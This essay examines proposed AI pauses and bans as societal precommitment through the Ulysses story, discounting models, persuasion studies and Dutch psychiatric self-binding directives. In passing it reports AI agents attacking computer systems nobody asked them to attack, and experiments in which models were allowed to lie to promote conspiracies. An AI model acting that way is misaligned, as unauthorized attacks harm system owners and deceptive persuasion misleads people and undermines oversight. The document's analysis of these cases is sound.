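# AI Pauses as Collective Precommitment: The Ulysses Argument and Its Limits

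## What it means for a society to tie its own hands over AI

Precommitment means acting now to make a later choice impossible or harder, because one expects to choose badly. For example, a smoker might give their cigarettes to a friend, or a saver might put money into an account that charges for early withdrawal. Some of the people who want to halt or slow the development of advanced AI make the same argument for binding restrictions. They expect each more capable system to be hard to refuse once it is within reach, because of the money, medicine or military advantage it would bring. So they want societies to adopt laws or treaties now that will still hold then.

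The argument is attractive because it presents a restriction as something people impose on themselves. But voters change their minds, and new voters replace old ones. If most people in 2035 want to lift a restriction, it is not obvious why the wishes of most people in 2027 should stop them. For centuries before anyone asked about AI, writers on constitutions had worked on the question of when a restriction adopted by one majority stays legitimate after a later majority has changed its mind, often using a story from Homer to explain it.

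### The story and its five parts

In the twelfth book of the *Odyssey*, the sorceress Circe warns Ulysses (Odysseus in Greek) about the Sirens, whose singing draws sailors to their island, where a great heap of bones lies around them. She tells him to stop his crew's ears with wax and, if he wants to listen himself, to have the crew tie him to the mast. Ulysses explains the plan to his men and orders them to bind him "more tightly still", in a translation hosted by Perseids, if he begs to be freed. When he does beg, nodding at them with a frown in the version on Ellopos, two of the crew, Perimedes and Eurylochus, add more cords. Once the ship has passed the island, the men take out the wax and untie him.

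The story has five parts that any collective version of it also needs.

1. An earlier chooser. This is Ulysses before the island, giving orders with a clear head.
2. A foreseen temptation. Ulysses has never heard the song and knows about it only because Circe has told him.
3. A binding device, meaning whatever holds the commitment in place. Ulysses uses rope. For AI it might be a law, a treaty, an independent agency or a restriction that manufacturers build into chips.
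4. Someone who carries out the instruction. The crew row on, and they can hear neither the song nor anything Ulysses says about it.
5. A release condition, the event, finding or vote that ends the restriction. Here it is the ship's passing out of range, and what Ulysses wants in the meantime has no bearing on it.

Short retellings tend to leave out that the Sirens offer knowledge. The Dickinson College Commentaries point out that the Sirens promise the kind of thing bards deliver elsewhere in the poem, and that they claim their listeners sail home knowing more. This complicates the story's usual moral. A temptation here means a foreseeable pull that changes what people choose without giving them better reasons, whereas learning changes their minds through new evidence or better argument. Ulysses at the mast might sincerely report that he was learning something, and a crew with wax in their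 ears could not check whether he was.

The wax stops the crew from hearing the song, while the rope lets Ulysses hear it but stops him from acting on it. Proposals about AI differ in much the same way.

A Ulysses contract is an agreement in which a person or group asks others to hold them to a decision even if they later demand release. Doctors and lawyers use the phrase for instructions that patients write ahead of an illness. Precommitment is a broader idea, since a person can precommit without a helper, for example by using a locked box. The term also applies to bargaining, as when a general burns a bridge to convince the enemy that the army will not retreat. Thomas Schelling described that use in 1956, and in the same year Robert Strotz separately modelled how someone might gain by limiting their own future choices. A pause on AI could serve either purpose, reassuring rival countries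 or restraining the country that adopts it, but only self-restraint resembles what Ulysses did. Entrenchment means making a rule harder to repeal than an ordinary law. The US Congress can repeal a statute by simple majority, whereas a constitutional amendment normally needs two thirds of both houses and then three quarters of the states.

### Pause, pacing and ban

In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2026) uses "capability restraint" to mean the ability to steer and hold back AI development when safety requires it. People who agree that the world needs more of this ability disagree widely about how much to restrain AI development, and for how long.

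A pause temporarily halts specified AI development. The best-known call for one is the March 2023 open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. According to the Longterm Wiki, the letter asked for a six-month moratorium on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, and gathered more than 30,000 signatures. According to a 2024 article in Time, the campaign group PauseAI went further and proposed an international treaty that would pause development everywhere.

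Pacing slows development without stopping it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, asked developers to improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up, and wrote that this does not mean halting training. According to the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2026), in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”*, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk quickly co-signed and the White House pushed back.

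A ban forbids AI development without setting an end date. Proposed bans usually target superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the best humans at virtually all intellectual tasks. In *Close the Gates*, Anthony Aguirre (2023) argued against developing superhuman general-purpose AI. The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence called for prohibiting superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and the public strongly supports building it. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, the campaigner Andrea Miotti (2026) urged governments to act without waiting for another warning shot. A bill from US senator Bernie Sanders and a draft international treaty would legally restrict AI development.

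For the Ulysses argument, the main difference between these proposals is how the restriction ends. A six-month pause ends on a set date whether or not the technology is safer by then, as if the crew were told to untie Ulysses after an hour even if the ship was still near the Sirens. Under the 2025 statement, the restriction would end when certain conditions are met, though someone still has to decide when they are. A ban with no terms for ending it leaves that decision to whoever later has the power to repeal it.

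Pacing fits the Ulysses story least well, because the developers remain in control. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares it to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 km/h to 50 when the only safe course is to stop. In his second essay on pacing, Amodei offered a 14-day wait before Anthropic would use a new frontier model in research on improving later ones. Häggström then decided that slowing to 85 km/h was a more accurate comparison than slowing to 50.

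Opponents doubt that a pause would be temporary. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, the LessWrong writer wolajacy (2026) argues that current progress depends on investment momentum that would be hard to restart, so halting now would probably lead to an AI winter and perhaps mean that superintelligence is never built. Wolajacy considers that outcome worse than a moderate risk of extinction. On this view, a pause is like Ulysses's crew ceasing to row near the island, which would also keep them from getting home.

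### Whose choice the restriction carries out

A government ban is paternalistic when it overrides people's choices for their own good, whereas a precommitment is meant to carry out a choice that the same people made earlier. The two can look identical to a bystander. Someone who saw sailors tightening the ropes on Ulysses as he told them to stop would not know that he had ordered them to do so beforehand. Calling an AI pause a precommitment is therefore partly a claim about what people chose earlier, and that claim can be false.

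A society ties its own hands only if those who make the commitment are the same people it later restrains. Ulysses at the mast is the man who gave the order. When a country's citizens say "we decided", "we" may cover one electorate at the start and a rather different one fifteen years later, including people who were children at the time of the vote. If the people who now want release took no part in the decision, the restriction may still be a good law, but they are not keeping their own word by obeying it.

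The temptation must also be real, and this is much less clear for AI than in Homer. People who favour restraint often grant that AI's promise is attractive. Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, discussing an international agreement on the podcast Clearer Thinking, said that a superintelligence people could steer might bring abundance they could not reach without it. Wanting that abundance is not a mistake, and it is a temptation in the relevant sense only if it leads people to accept a danger they would refuse on reflection. The essay *What if we just didn't build AGI* (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most of what humans can) lists other pulls, including the project's intellectual allure and the fear that a rival state will get there first. The allure looks like such a temptation, but the fear may be a good reason to go ahead if the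 rival really is close.

Ulysses also had a goddess to warn him about the Sirens. Nobody in the AI debate has so reliable a source, and experts have disagreed about whether there is anything to fear. In 2024 Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Meta, compared the worry to "worrying about turbojet safety in 1920", as quoted in Time. The remark is dated, because AI has advanced a great deal since then, but the disagreement remains. A *New York Times* editorial argued that human society can restrain a dangerous innovation "once it decides to". In *The sirens of the AI apocalypse*, the philosopher Sasha Mudd replies that this leaves out the hard part, which is how a society comes to recognise the danger at all. Benefits such as cured diseases are easy to picture, while most people hear about losing control of a superintelligence in terms of probabilities and alignment failures. If Mudd is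 right, a society may be drawn to AI's benefits long before it sees the danger clearly enough to prepare.

Lastly, the chooser must have consented to being bound, not just preferred the policy. The Longterm Wiki cites a Future of Life Institute poll in which 64% of Americans agreed that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is provably safe. This shows support for a restriction, but not whether the same people would want it to hold if they later came to oppose it, and many of them might be alarmed by the suggestion. Ulysses predicted that he would beg to be released and told his crew how to respond. The nearest political equivalent would be a measure that voters or their representatives adopt knowing that they are making it hard to undo.

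A restriction on AI can fail all of these tests and still be justified. If one company's training run endangers people who never agreed to the risk, a government can stop it for the same reason that it stops a factory from poisoning a river. That reason doesn't depend on what anyone's earlier self chose. The Ulysses argument has a narrower use, as a reason to keep a restriction in place when most of the people bound by it want it loosened and present public support can no longer justify it.

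### Who has applied the image to AI

The most direct use of the Ulysses story is a short post on the forum LessWrong, *Humanity needs a Ulysses Pact for AI*, by Lukas N. P. Egger. For Egger, the song is the promise of breakthroughs, acceleration and great rewards, and the danger is existential risk, the risk of human extinction or something comparably final. Egger complains that most discussion dwells on either how dangerous the song is or how lovely it is, and would rather people asked what could bind them to the mast and protect the ears of their fellow travellers. The stated aim is to hear the song and survive it, so the post argues for choosing limits on development early, not for giving AI up. It does not specify what would bind humanity, who would enforce the pact or on what terms it would be lifted.

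A reader objected to Egger that Ulysses, once untied, could have ordered the ship to turn back and, when his men refused, found a new crew who knew nothing about the island. The reader also quoted the children's story in which Frog puts the cookies in a box so that he and Toad will stop eating them, and Toad points out that they can open the box. A society faces much the same problem, since elections exist to let voters replace their leaders, and new leaders can undo a commitment.

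Other writers apply the Ulysses image to people's use of AI, with little connection to the pace of its development. The economist Dani Rodrik (2026), in *The Five Stages of AI Grief*, describes how a chatbot wrote him a competent policy memo on a crisis in care and then turned one of his manuscripts into a funny comedy routine. He concludes that people must find ways to restrain the use of AI before they cede too much to it, and he compares it to performance-enhancing drugs. Aditya Sinha (2026), in *Modern-day Ulysses on AI sea*, reports that Rodrik invoked Ulysses here, and objects that the image leaves out the most interesting people in the story, the ones who tied the knots. Sinha's example is a student with a midnight deadline, who faces the temptation alone with nothing to restrain them. Sinha would have licensing bodies impose the restraints, as in aviation, where pilots must log three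 take-offs and landings every 90 days before they carry passengers. Nick Lichtenberg (2026), in *The AI Odyssey*, uses the image even more loosely, taking Christopher Nolan's film of the *Odyssey* as the occasion for an essay on people's private fear that they cannot resist a chatbot's shortcuts.

Little has been written about how a society could bind itself over AI. A short forum post applies the Ulysses image to limits on developing AI, and a handful of columns apply it to students and office workers, but none of them explains what a country would have to do to bind itself. Most of the theory comes from constitutional thought. Jon Elster's *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) notes that many writers have treated constitutions as a way for a political community to protect itself against its own predictable tendency to decide unwisely. It quotes an early example from Spinoza, the seventeenth-century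 Dutch philosopher, who observed that the kings of Persia could not repeal laws once they had established them. Spinoza treated fundamental laws as the king's permanent decrees, so ministers who refuse a command contrary to those laws are obeying him completely, just as the crew obeyed Ulysses by refusing to untie him. Spinoza's case is easier than a democracy's in one respect, because a single person, the king, gives both the permanent decree and the later command.

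## How a foreseeable temptation overturns a considered decision

Spinoza's ministers could ignore the king's command because a permanent decree outranked it. A democracy that holds its citizens to an earlier decision needs another reason to prefer that decision to a later one. Coming first is a poor reason, since people usually know more later. A better reason, found by economists and psychologists, is that people's preferences can reverse because time has passed, even when they have learned nothing new.

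### Why people abandon plans that are going well

Strotz (1956), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, imagined a person who decides how to spread a fixed stock of consumption over the coming years and can revise the plan at any time. He concluded that this person would generally not keep to the plan, even if everything turned out exactly as expected.

The trouble comes from discounting, or giving less weight to satisfactions that are further away. Strotz used the example of champagne on 26 September. If the date matters because it is someone's birthday, its weight stays the same all year. But if the champagne counts for less only because it is months away, its weight grows as the date approaches, and the person may come to prefer it to something they ranked higher in March.

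Discounting avoids this only if each extra year of delay multiplies an outcome's weight by the same factor k. An outcome t years away then has the weight kᵗ, and the relative importance of 1957 and 1958 is the same in 1956 as in 1957. People who discount in any other way will revise their plans. Strotz supposed that most people start life with a discount function that falls steeply over short delays and then levels off, which would explain why people so often resolve to start next month rather than now.

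The psychologist George Ainslie gave this idea a specific discount curve and experimental support. His *Specious Reward* (1975) credited Strotz with noticing that people change their preferences without learning anything new about their situation. His later review, *Pure Hyperbolic Discount Curves Predict “Eyes Open” Self-Control* (2012), gives the usual formula, in which a reward's present value is its immediate value divided by 1 + kD, where D is the delay and k measures impatience. Experimenters found that people who preferred 50 dollars in one year to 100 dollars in three years often did not prefer 50 dollars in four years to 100 dollars in six, although the gap is two years in both cases. The formula reproduces this. If k is 2 per year, the 50 dollars is worth about 16.7 and the 100 dollars about 14.3. With both payments three years further off, the values are about 5.6 and 7.7, so the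 larger payment is now worth more.

Pigeons reverse their preferences in the same way. In one of Ainslie's experiments, pigeons pecked a key whose only effect was to prevent a later choice between a little food immediately and more food after a delay. The pattern extends beyond small rewards. When people compared public programmes with benefits up to a century away, their choices followed a similar curve.

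The standard formula in behavioural economics is a simpler one, which *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* (Laibson, 1997) adapted from a model of altruism between generations. It gives an immediate outcome a weight of 1 and outcomes one, two and three periods away weights of βδ, βδ² and βδ³. The factor δ represents ordinary patience and applies once for every period of delay. The factor β, a number between 0 and 1, further reduces the weight of everything that is not immediate. This produces present bias, the habit of giving extra weight to immediate outcomes. While two outcomes both lie in the future, β reduces both weights by the same proportion and doesn't affect the comparison. When one of them arrives, β applies only to the other.

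A person who foresees giving in to temptation has a reason to limit their own options. Laibson pointed out that homes and pensions protect people's savings partly because they are hard to turn into cash quickly, and that easier access to the money could leave people worse off. In field trials since then, some savers have chosen accounts that lock their money away.

### A worked example

Suppose that a developer can launch a risky AI system that would bring a country a benefit B of 60 at once and a cost C of 100 one period later. Let β be 0.5 and δ be 1. One period before the launch, the benefit and the cost both lie in the future, so the country's people value the launch at

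0.5 × 60 − 0.5 × 100 = −20

and refuse it. When the moment of choice comes, the benefit counts in full. The launch is now worth

60 − 0.5 × 100 = +10

and they go ahead, having discovered nothing about the system in the meantime.

The same steps work for any numbers. One period ahead, the launch is worth βδB − βδ²C, which is negative whenever B is less than δC. At the moment of choice it is worth B − βδC, which is positive whenever B is greater than βδC. By the earlier chooser's standards, then, a binding restriction helps only when

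βδC < B < δC.

In the example, the decision is reversed when the benefit is between 50 and 100. If the benefit were below 50, people would refuse the launch even at the last moment and would need no precommitment. If it were above 100, they would have wanted the launch all along. The range has a width of (1 − β)δC, so it vanishes when β is 1, however large the danger. Anyone who defends a pause on these grounds must therefore claim both that the technology is dangerous and that future decision-makers will be biased.

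Now suppose that, before the launch, new safety research lowers the expected cost. The table shows the value of the launch at the original cost and at two lower ones.

| Cost | Value one period ahead | Value at the moment of choice |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −20 | +10 |
| 70 | −5 | +25 |
| 40 | +10 | +40 |

At a cost of 40, the earlier chooser would also want the launch after hearing the same news. A pause that nobody can lift then deprives people of something they would have wanted at both times. The middle row, with a cost of 70, is more awkward for those who demand that the pause be lifted. The later chooser is right that the danger has fallen, but the earlier chooser, knowing this too, would still refuse to launch.

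Strotz thought uncertainty keeps people from precommitting more often. They are unsure what they will want or what opportunities will arise, so they give something up to keep their options open. In the example, let p be the chance that the cost turns out to be 40 rather than 100. Without a rope, people will launch in either case, which the earlier chooser values at 10p − 20(1 − p), or 30p − 20. A permanent rope prevents the launch and is worth 0, so it is better than no rope only if p is below two thirds. A rope that came off only if the cost proved to be 40 would be worth 10p and would beat both. But somebody has to judge the cost at the time, and that person may feel the same pull as everyone else.

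These calculations all use the earlier chooser's preferences as the standard, and that choice needs defending. Strotz compared a person over time to a family of brothers who take turns running an estate, and doubted that there was any neutral way to say whose wishes should count. In practice, he suggested trusting people's decisions about future dates as long as none of those dates is near. He would let someone make a binding commitment, for example, if it started a couple of years later. On this view, the earlier decision deserves respect because the person who made it was distant from both the benefit and the harm. Voters who adopt a pause in the week after a frightening accident, to begin at once, have much less of that distance.

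Ainslie objects that Laibson's formula makes temptation arrive too suddenly. In the choice between 50 and 100 dollars, both payments were at least a year away, so under the formula β would have cancelled out and nobody should have changed their mind. If the smoother curve is right, the benefits of a new AI system could begin to sway legislators well before anyone can launch it, and legislators would have less time to decide calmly than the worked example suggests.

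### Breaking a good plan for good reasons

People can also abandon a good plan without any weakness of will. In *Rules Rather than Discretion*, Kydland and Prescott (1977) described planners who agree on their goals, understand the effects of their policies and take the whole future into account. In one example, society would be better off if nobody built houses on a flood plain. Once houses stand there, the best policy is to protect them with dams and levees. People can predict this, so they build unless a law forbids it, and the government ends up paying for flood defences even though it chose the best policy for its situation at every point.

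A pause on AI could fail largely because companies expect it to. Suppose they expect the government to give in once enough expensive data centres stand idle. They then build the data centres during the pause, and lifting it becomes the sensible policy even for a government that cares only about the public good. If the companies had believed that the pause would last, they would have built less, and the government would have been under less pressure to lift it.

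Kydland and Prescott concluded that policymakers should follow rules, and insisted that this was not because policymakers are stupid or evil. They wanted the rules to be simple, so that everyone could see when a government broke them, and slow to change except in emergencies. They suggested, for example, that Congress pass monetary and fiscal rules that would take effect only after two years.

Jon Elster's *Ulysses Unbound* draws a further distinction, between passion and interest. For Elster, passions include cravings as well as emotions such as anger and fear. Seneca tells how Julius Caesar, after winning the civil war, found letters to his enemy Pompey from men who had opposed him or stayed neutral, and burned them to avoid becoming angry. Passions tend to fade, so a waiting period is often enough protection against them. An interest is a lasting stake in the outcome. Investors who stand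 to profit from the end of a pause will want it to end just as much after a waiting period, so resisting them requires a rule that is hard to repeal.

### Telling temptation from learning and from a race

When a later majority asks to lift the restriction, the earlier majority might have agreed if it had the same evidence. In that case people have learned something, and the argument for holding them to the restriction is gone. If the earlier majority would still refuse, and the later one would want to go ahead even if its rivals reliably stopped, then the benefits themselves are tempting the later majority, as in the worked example. If the later majority would rather stop along with its rivals, it is in a race.

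Although nobody can rerun a past vote with new evidence, a legislature can write down its reasons when it adopts a restriction so that later voters can check whether those reasons still hold.

Amodei's change of mind about slowing AI down is a fairly clear case of learning. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones, and he compares the idea to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026, AI was helping to build its own successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. In both years, Amodei judged a pause by whether researchers could use the extra time well. Someone with the same standard could turn against a slowdown after seeing evidence that alignment methods had become reliable, and that would also be learning.

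Profit is often a weaker example of temptation than it looks. Suppose a company would receive the whole benefit of 60 in the worked example but bear only a fifth of the cost. With the same present bias, it values the launch at +20 one period ahead and at +50 at the moment of choice, so it wants to launch at both times. It has an interest in Elster's sense, and it made no earlier decision against launching for a precommitment to protect. A government may still have excellent grounds for stopping the launch, because other people would bear the other four fifths of the cost.

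Cures are a harder case, because whether they are a temptation depends on what the earlier majority took into account when it chose a pause. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and writes that his own father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. A dying patient who wants a pause lifted is not mistaken about the value of a cure. However, a majority that thought carefully about a pause would have known that there would be such patients. If it gave their lives full weight, seeing them later is moving but adds no information. If it overlooked them or badly underestimated what AI could do for them, the demand to lift the pause partly corrects an error.

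Dependence on AI products resembles the flood plain case. Once hospitals and businesses have reorganised their work around a system, withdrawing it would do damage, so a government has good reason to let them keep it. A government that wants to prevent this has to act before the system is released. But a pause on training more powerful systems would let people keep the products they already use, so dependence is a stronger argument for careful releases than for expecting such a pause to collapse.

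Fear of rivals usually fails the test for temptation. Sánchez-Cuenca (1997), in *Institutional commitments and democracy*, separates commitments that guard against a change of preference from those that help people cooperate. In a cooperation problem, what is best for each party differs from what is best for all of them, regardless of the passage of time. Suppose that two states each value a joint halt at 3, building alone at 2, a race in which both build at 1, and halting alone at 0. Each will halt if it is sure that the other will, and build if it expects the other to build. A state that builds for that reason has not reversed a decision. It might still gain by visibly committing itself to halt, because a rival with the same preferences would then do best to halt too. If the rival instead values building alone at 4, it will keep building, and the committed state will end up with 0.

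Much of the pressure on AI companies comes from their rivals. In Amodei's three-step plan, Anthropic takes only the first step alone, by letting outside evaluators work inside the company. The limits on the speed of progress depend on agreement with other companies and governments. Anthropic also pointed to its competitors when it dropped an earlier safety pledge in 2026. But a government or company that simply wants the benefits of AI can use a rival as an excuse. Offering a joint halt that each side can verify would help show which motive is at work, since a state that is racing only because its rivals are has reason to accept.

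### When AI does the persuading

Like the Sirens, AI systems might themselves persuade people to lift a restriction on AI. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on how persuasive current systems are, with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with an AI or a human persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

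The AI systems moved opinion 8.2 points further than ordinary people recruited online did, and 5.6 points further than the best performers from a persuasion tournament. They also beat 56 elite debaters by 4.6 points, although the debaters included four world champions, had picked the topics themselves and had spent about eight paid hours preparing. Of the participants who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to the groups of humans. In another experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

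Why the AI had this advantage bears on whether such persuasion counts as temptation. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and the debaters' 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over debaters who had received extra coaching fell from 4.1 points to zero. The AI seems to have won largely by giving people more information in the time available, and if the information is true, taking it in is an ordinary way to learn.

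The information can also be false. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model told to argue for or against it and allowed to lie. The models could raise belief substantially as well as lower it, and participants found the ones that promoted conspiracies more informative. Telling the models to give only accurate information made them much less effective at promoting conspiracies, and later corrections reversed the increase in belief. People who feel a chatbot has taught them something may therefore be wrong. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, draws the line between persuasion and manipulation at deception, since persuasion gives people reasons they can inspect and reject. To tell whether a majority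 had learned from AI or been deceived by it, someone would have to check the claims that changed their minds.

It is less clear how much AI changes minds outside experiments. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found in two survey experiments with 19,145 participants that leading models outperformed standard campaign advertisements. But participants in survey experiments typically have a conversation that researchers have set up to persuade them. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested something closer to everyday use. It randomly assigned 3,160 people to a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up, an unmodified chatbot, or an unmodified chatbot followed by a single openly persuasive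 conversation.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no policy question. The one openly persuasive conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the threat to democracy, because chatbots cannot force users into such conversations. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, likewise argues that the superhuman persuasion in these studies has not appeared in the real world.

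These results count against the fear that chatbots will covertly persuade voters to abandon a pause while people use them for other things, though a single percentage point can decide a close referendum. They are less reassuring about voters who ask a chatbot how to vote, since those voters have started an open conversation themselves. The covert chatbot also argued against whatever each participant already believed, so the experiment could not show what would happen if the most popular systems all pushed a country in one direction.

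Disclosure offers some protection. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment on 60 UK policy questions in which some participants saw a card before the chat that revealed the chatbot's persuasive purpose and exact instructions. Disclosing the purpose made the chatbot less persuasive. A government could require the same disclosure before a vote on lifting a pause, and leave time for corrections. If support for lifting the pause survived both, AI's role in creating that support would be no reason to disregard it.

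## People who bind themselves: psychiatric directives and savings accounts

Some psychiatric patients and bank customers expect to abandon a good plan, so they get help sticking to it. They are clearer examples of self-binding than any political case, because the person who sets the restriction is plainly the person it later limits.

### How a psychiatric directive works

A self-binding directive is the medical form of the Ulysses contract. Patients who are well consent to compulsory treatment in a future crisis and instruct clinicians to overrule them if they then refuse it. It suits illnesses that come and go, above all bipolar disorder, in which people swing between depression and mania. Mania is a state of high energy and poor judgement that can feel wonderful. Ruhr University Bochum (2023), summarising its researchers' work, explains that patients often suffer social and financial damage,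 which they later regret, before they are ill enough for the law to allow compulsory care.

Thomas Szasz, a psychiatrist famous for opposing coercion, proposed an early version of the idea. According to King's College London, he proposed a "psychiatric will" in 1982 mainly to let people avoid involuntary treatment, but accepted that those who dreaded psychosis might use one to ask for such treatment.

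The Netherlands has had a law on self-binding since 2008 and revised it in 2020. In 2025 the Dutch government consulted on a draft bill that sets out the whole procedure. Suppose a woman has had three manic episodes, each beginning with a week of sleeping four hours a night and ordering expensive things online. Under the draft, her directive would work as follows.

1. While she is well, she and the clinician in charge of her care write down those warning signs, the compulsory treatment she accepts and the longest it may last. They also record what will end the treatment, when the directive expires and which relatives to call.
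2. An independent doctor or other approved expert certifies that she can reasonably weigh her own interests in the matter. She signs, as do her clinician and the institution's medical director. She can withdraw the directive later, but only by the same procedure, including the certificate.
3. A year later she stops sleeping, and her sister phones the clinic. The woman says that she has never felt better and refuses treatment.
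4. Her clinician concludes that the warning signs have appeared and alerts the medical director, who arranges for a psychiatrist to examine her. If the public prosecutor agrees that she meets the legal criteria for compulsory care, the case goes to a judge.
5. The judge decides whether the circumstances she described have arisen, whether she meets the legal criteria, and whether the treatment she listed would prevent serious harm. If so, clinicians may treat her against her will, within the limits that she set.

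According to Nauta and Meynen's *Autonomy and compulsory care in the Netherlands* (2025), a Dutch judge can order compulsory care only after finding that a person's mental disorder creates a risk of harm and that no milder or voluntary treatment would work.

It is less clear how much earlier a directive lets clinicians step in. The original bill was meant to let them act before a patient met the danger test then in force, according to papers published by the Dutch senate (Eerste Kamer, 2006). The 2025 draft requires the ordinary criteria to be met as well as the patient's own, which suggests that the main benefits are speed and giving the patient a say over the treatment. But a psychiatrist interviewed for *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* (van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues, 2023) said that one patient's directive did allow treatment before the usual threshold.

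Few Dutch patients have a directive, and clinicians rarely treat anyone on the basis of one. The Dutch government blames the current law, which it says describes the procedure so incompletely that clinicians apply for an ordinary court order to be safe. The process can also be too slow for a patient who goes from well to severely manic within days. The draft law would therefore let clinicians begin the listed treatment once the prosecutor has petitioned the judge, who must rule within three working days. *Choosing to limit choice* warned in 2012 that too many detailed rules would undermine the power that the law was supposed to give patients. Each safeguard against treating a patient too early also makes it more likely that treatment will come too late, and an AI pause that needed several agencies to agree before it took effect would have the same weakness.

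### What patients say about it

The largest body of evidence on patients' views comes from *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021), a survey of people on the mailing list of the charity Bipolar UK. Of the 932 people diagnosed with bipolar disorder who completed it, 77% thought it was a good idea for someone's care plan to apply even if the person no longer agreed with it during an episode. Another 13% were neutral and 10% disagreed.

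The researchers then analysed the reasons 565 respondents gave in their own words. Of the 463 supporters among them, 89% wrote that illness distorts their thinking. Many described a definite switch, after which they wanted things they would never want when well, including death. Far fewer mentioned practical benefits such as getting treatment sooner, although that is the usual argument for directives in the academic literature. One respondent already gave staff permission to detain them and felt that they regained power by doing so.

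Of the 65 opponents, about half raised practical worries, for instance that a plan might be out of date by the time anyone used it. Two fifths thought that what people want during an episode can be just as valid as what they want when well. One opponent enjoyed being manic and got important things done in that state, and feared that psychiatrists would insist on treating it anyway. Unlike Ulysses, who had not yet heard the Sirens, this person had already experienced the state in question and thought it was worthwhile.

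These percentages probably overstate support among patients in general. Only 5.6% of the people on the mailing list responded (a figure that includes carers), and the question opened with the statement that some people think self-binding is a good idea. Still, many respondents were judging from experience. Of the 565 who gave reasons, 62% had been in hospital for their illness and 34% had been detained. Past detention was somewhat more common among supporters (36%) than among opponents (25%), the reverse of what one would expect if coercion turned people against the idea.

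Approving of a directive is also easier than writing one. *Why have I not been told about this?*, an earlier analysis of the same survey, found that 88% of respondents wanted to plan their care in advance but 64% had not done so. The Future of Life Institute's poll on superintelligence may hide a similar gap, since people give up nothing by telling a pollster they favour a restriction.

Van Melle and colleagues interviewed seven Dutch patients with directives, thirteen professionals who had worked with them and a policy expert. They mostly liked directives, as one would expect of people who had chosen to use them. The policy expert said that having a directive had sometimes reassured patients enough to continue treatment voluntarily. When directives failed, the reasons were mundane. One patient had requested medication immediately on admission in her directive, but the ward didn't learn of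 it for a week. When another patient's sister warned the clinic that the patient was becoming ill, staff replied that she had seemed fine the day before, but the sister was proved right within weeks.

Neither study measured whether directives prevent harm. In *Self-binding directives in psychiatric practice* (2023), Stephenson, Gieselmann and colleagues reviewed the arguments in 50 articles and called for pilot projects with capacity checks, help with drafting and independent review.

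### Whether the refusal counts

One of the British opponents, who claimed the right to make bad decisions, wrote, "Even when I'm mad, I'm still a human." The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser criticised Ulysses contracts along these lines in the 1980s. A patient who refuses treatment is a person with a will of her own, and the hospital will confine her, not her earlier self.

The philosopher Derek Parfit's work on personal identity makes the objection harder to dismiss. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he argued that psychological connection, such as shared memories and intentions, is what matters in a person's survival, and that it can be stronger or weaker. He imagined a young Russian socialist who expects to inherit land and wants to give it to the peasants. Fearing that his ideals will fade, the man signs a document that gives the land away and that only his wife can revoke. He makes her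 promise never to revoke it, even if he later begs her to, because a man without those ideals would no longer be him. If the older man is someone else, it is hard to see what right the younger one had to give away his property, even though the wife may well feel bound by her promise.

Some of the British supporters unknowingly gave grounds for this objection. One wrote that the plan should be followed because depression made them a different person. If that were literally true, it would be a reason not to follow the plan, since nobody can consent to treatment on a stranger's behalf.

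The standard reply relies on capacity, the ability to understand a decision and weigh what is at stake, and avoids the question of identity. Clinicians may override the woman's refusal because she currently cannot make this decision, so somebody has to make it for her, and her own instructions are a better guide than a doctor's guess. If she still has capacity, her refusal should normally stand, just as it would if she had changed her mind about an operation. Most of the British respondents seem to have assumed something like this, because they treated the loss of capacity as the reason for using a directive. The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities supports planning in advance but rejects this reply, because it regards the idea of impaired capacity as discriminatory.

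The reply makes the psychiatric contract less like the one in Homer. Nobody on the ship assessed Ulysses's capacity, and he could still follow what was happening and give orders. Some writers want directives that bind patients in the same way. *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder* describes the contracts as usually meant for a time when the patient is probably still legally competent. Gergel and colleagues, by contrast, call directives that apply regardless of capacity the most controversial kind.

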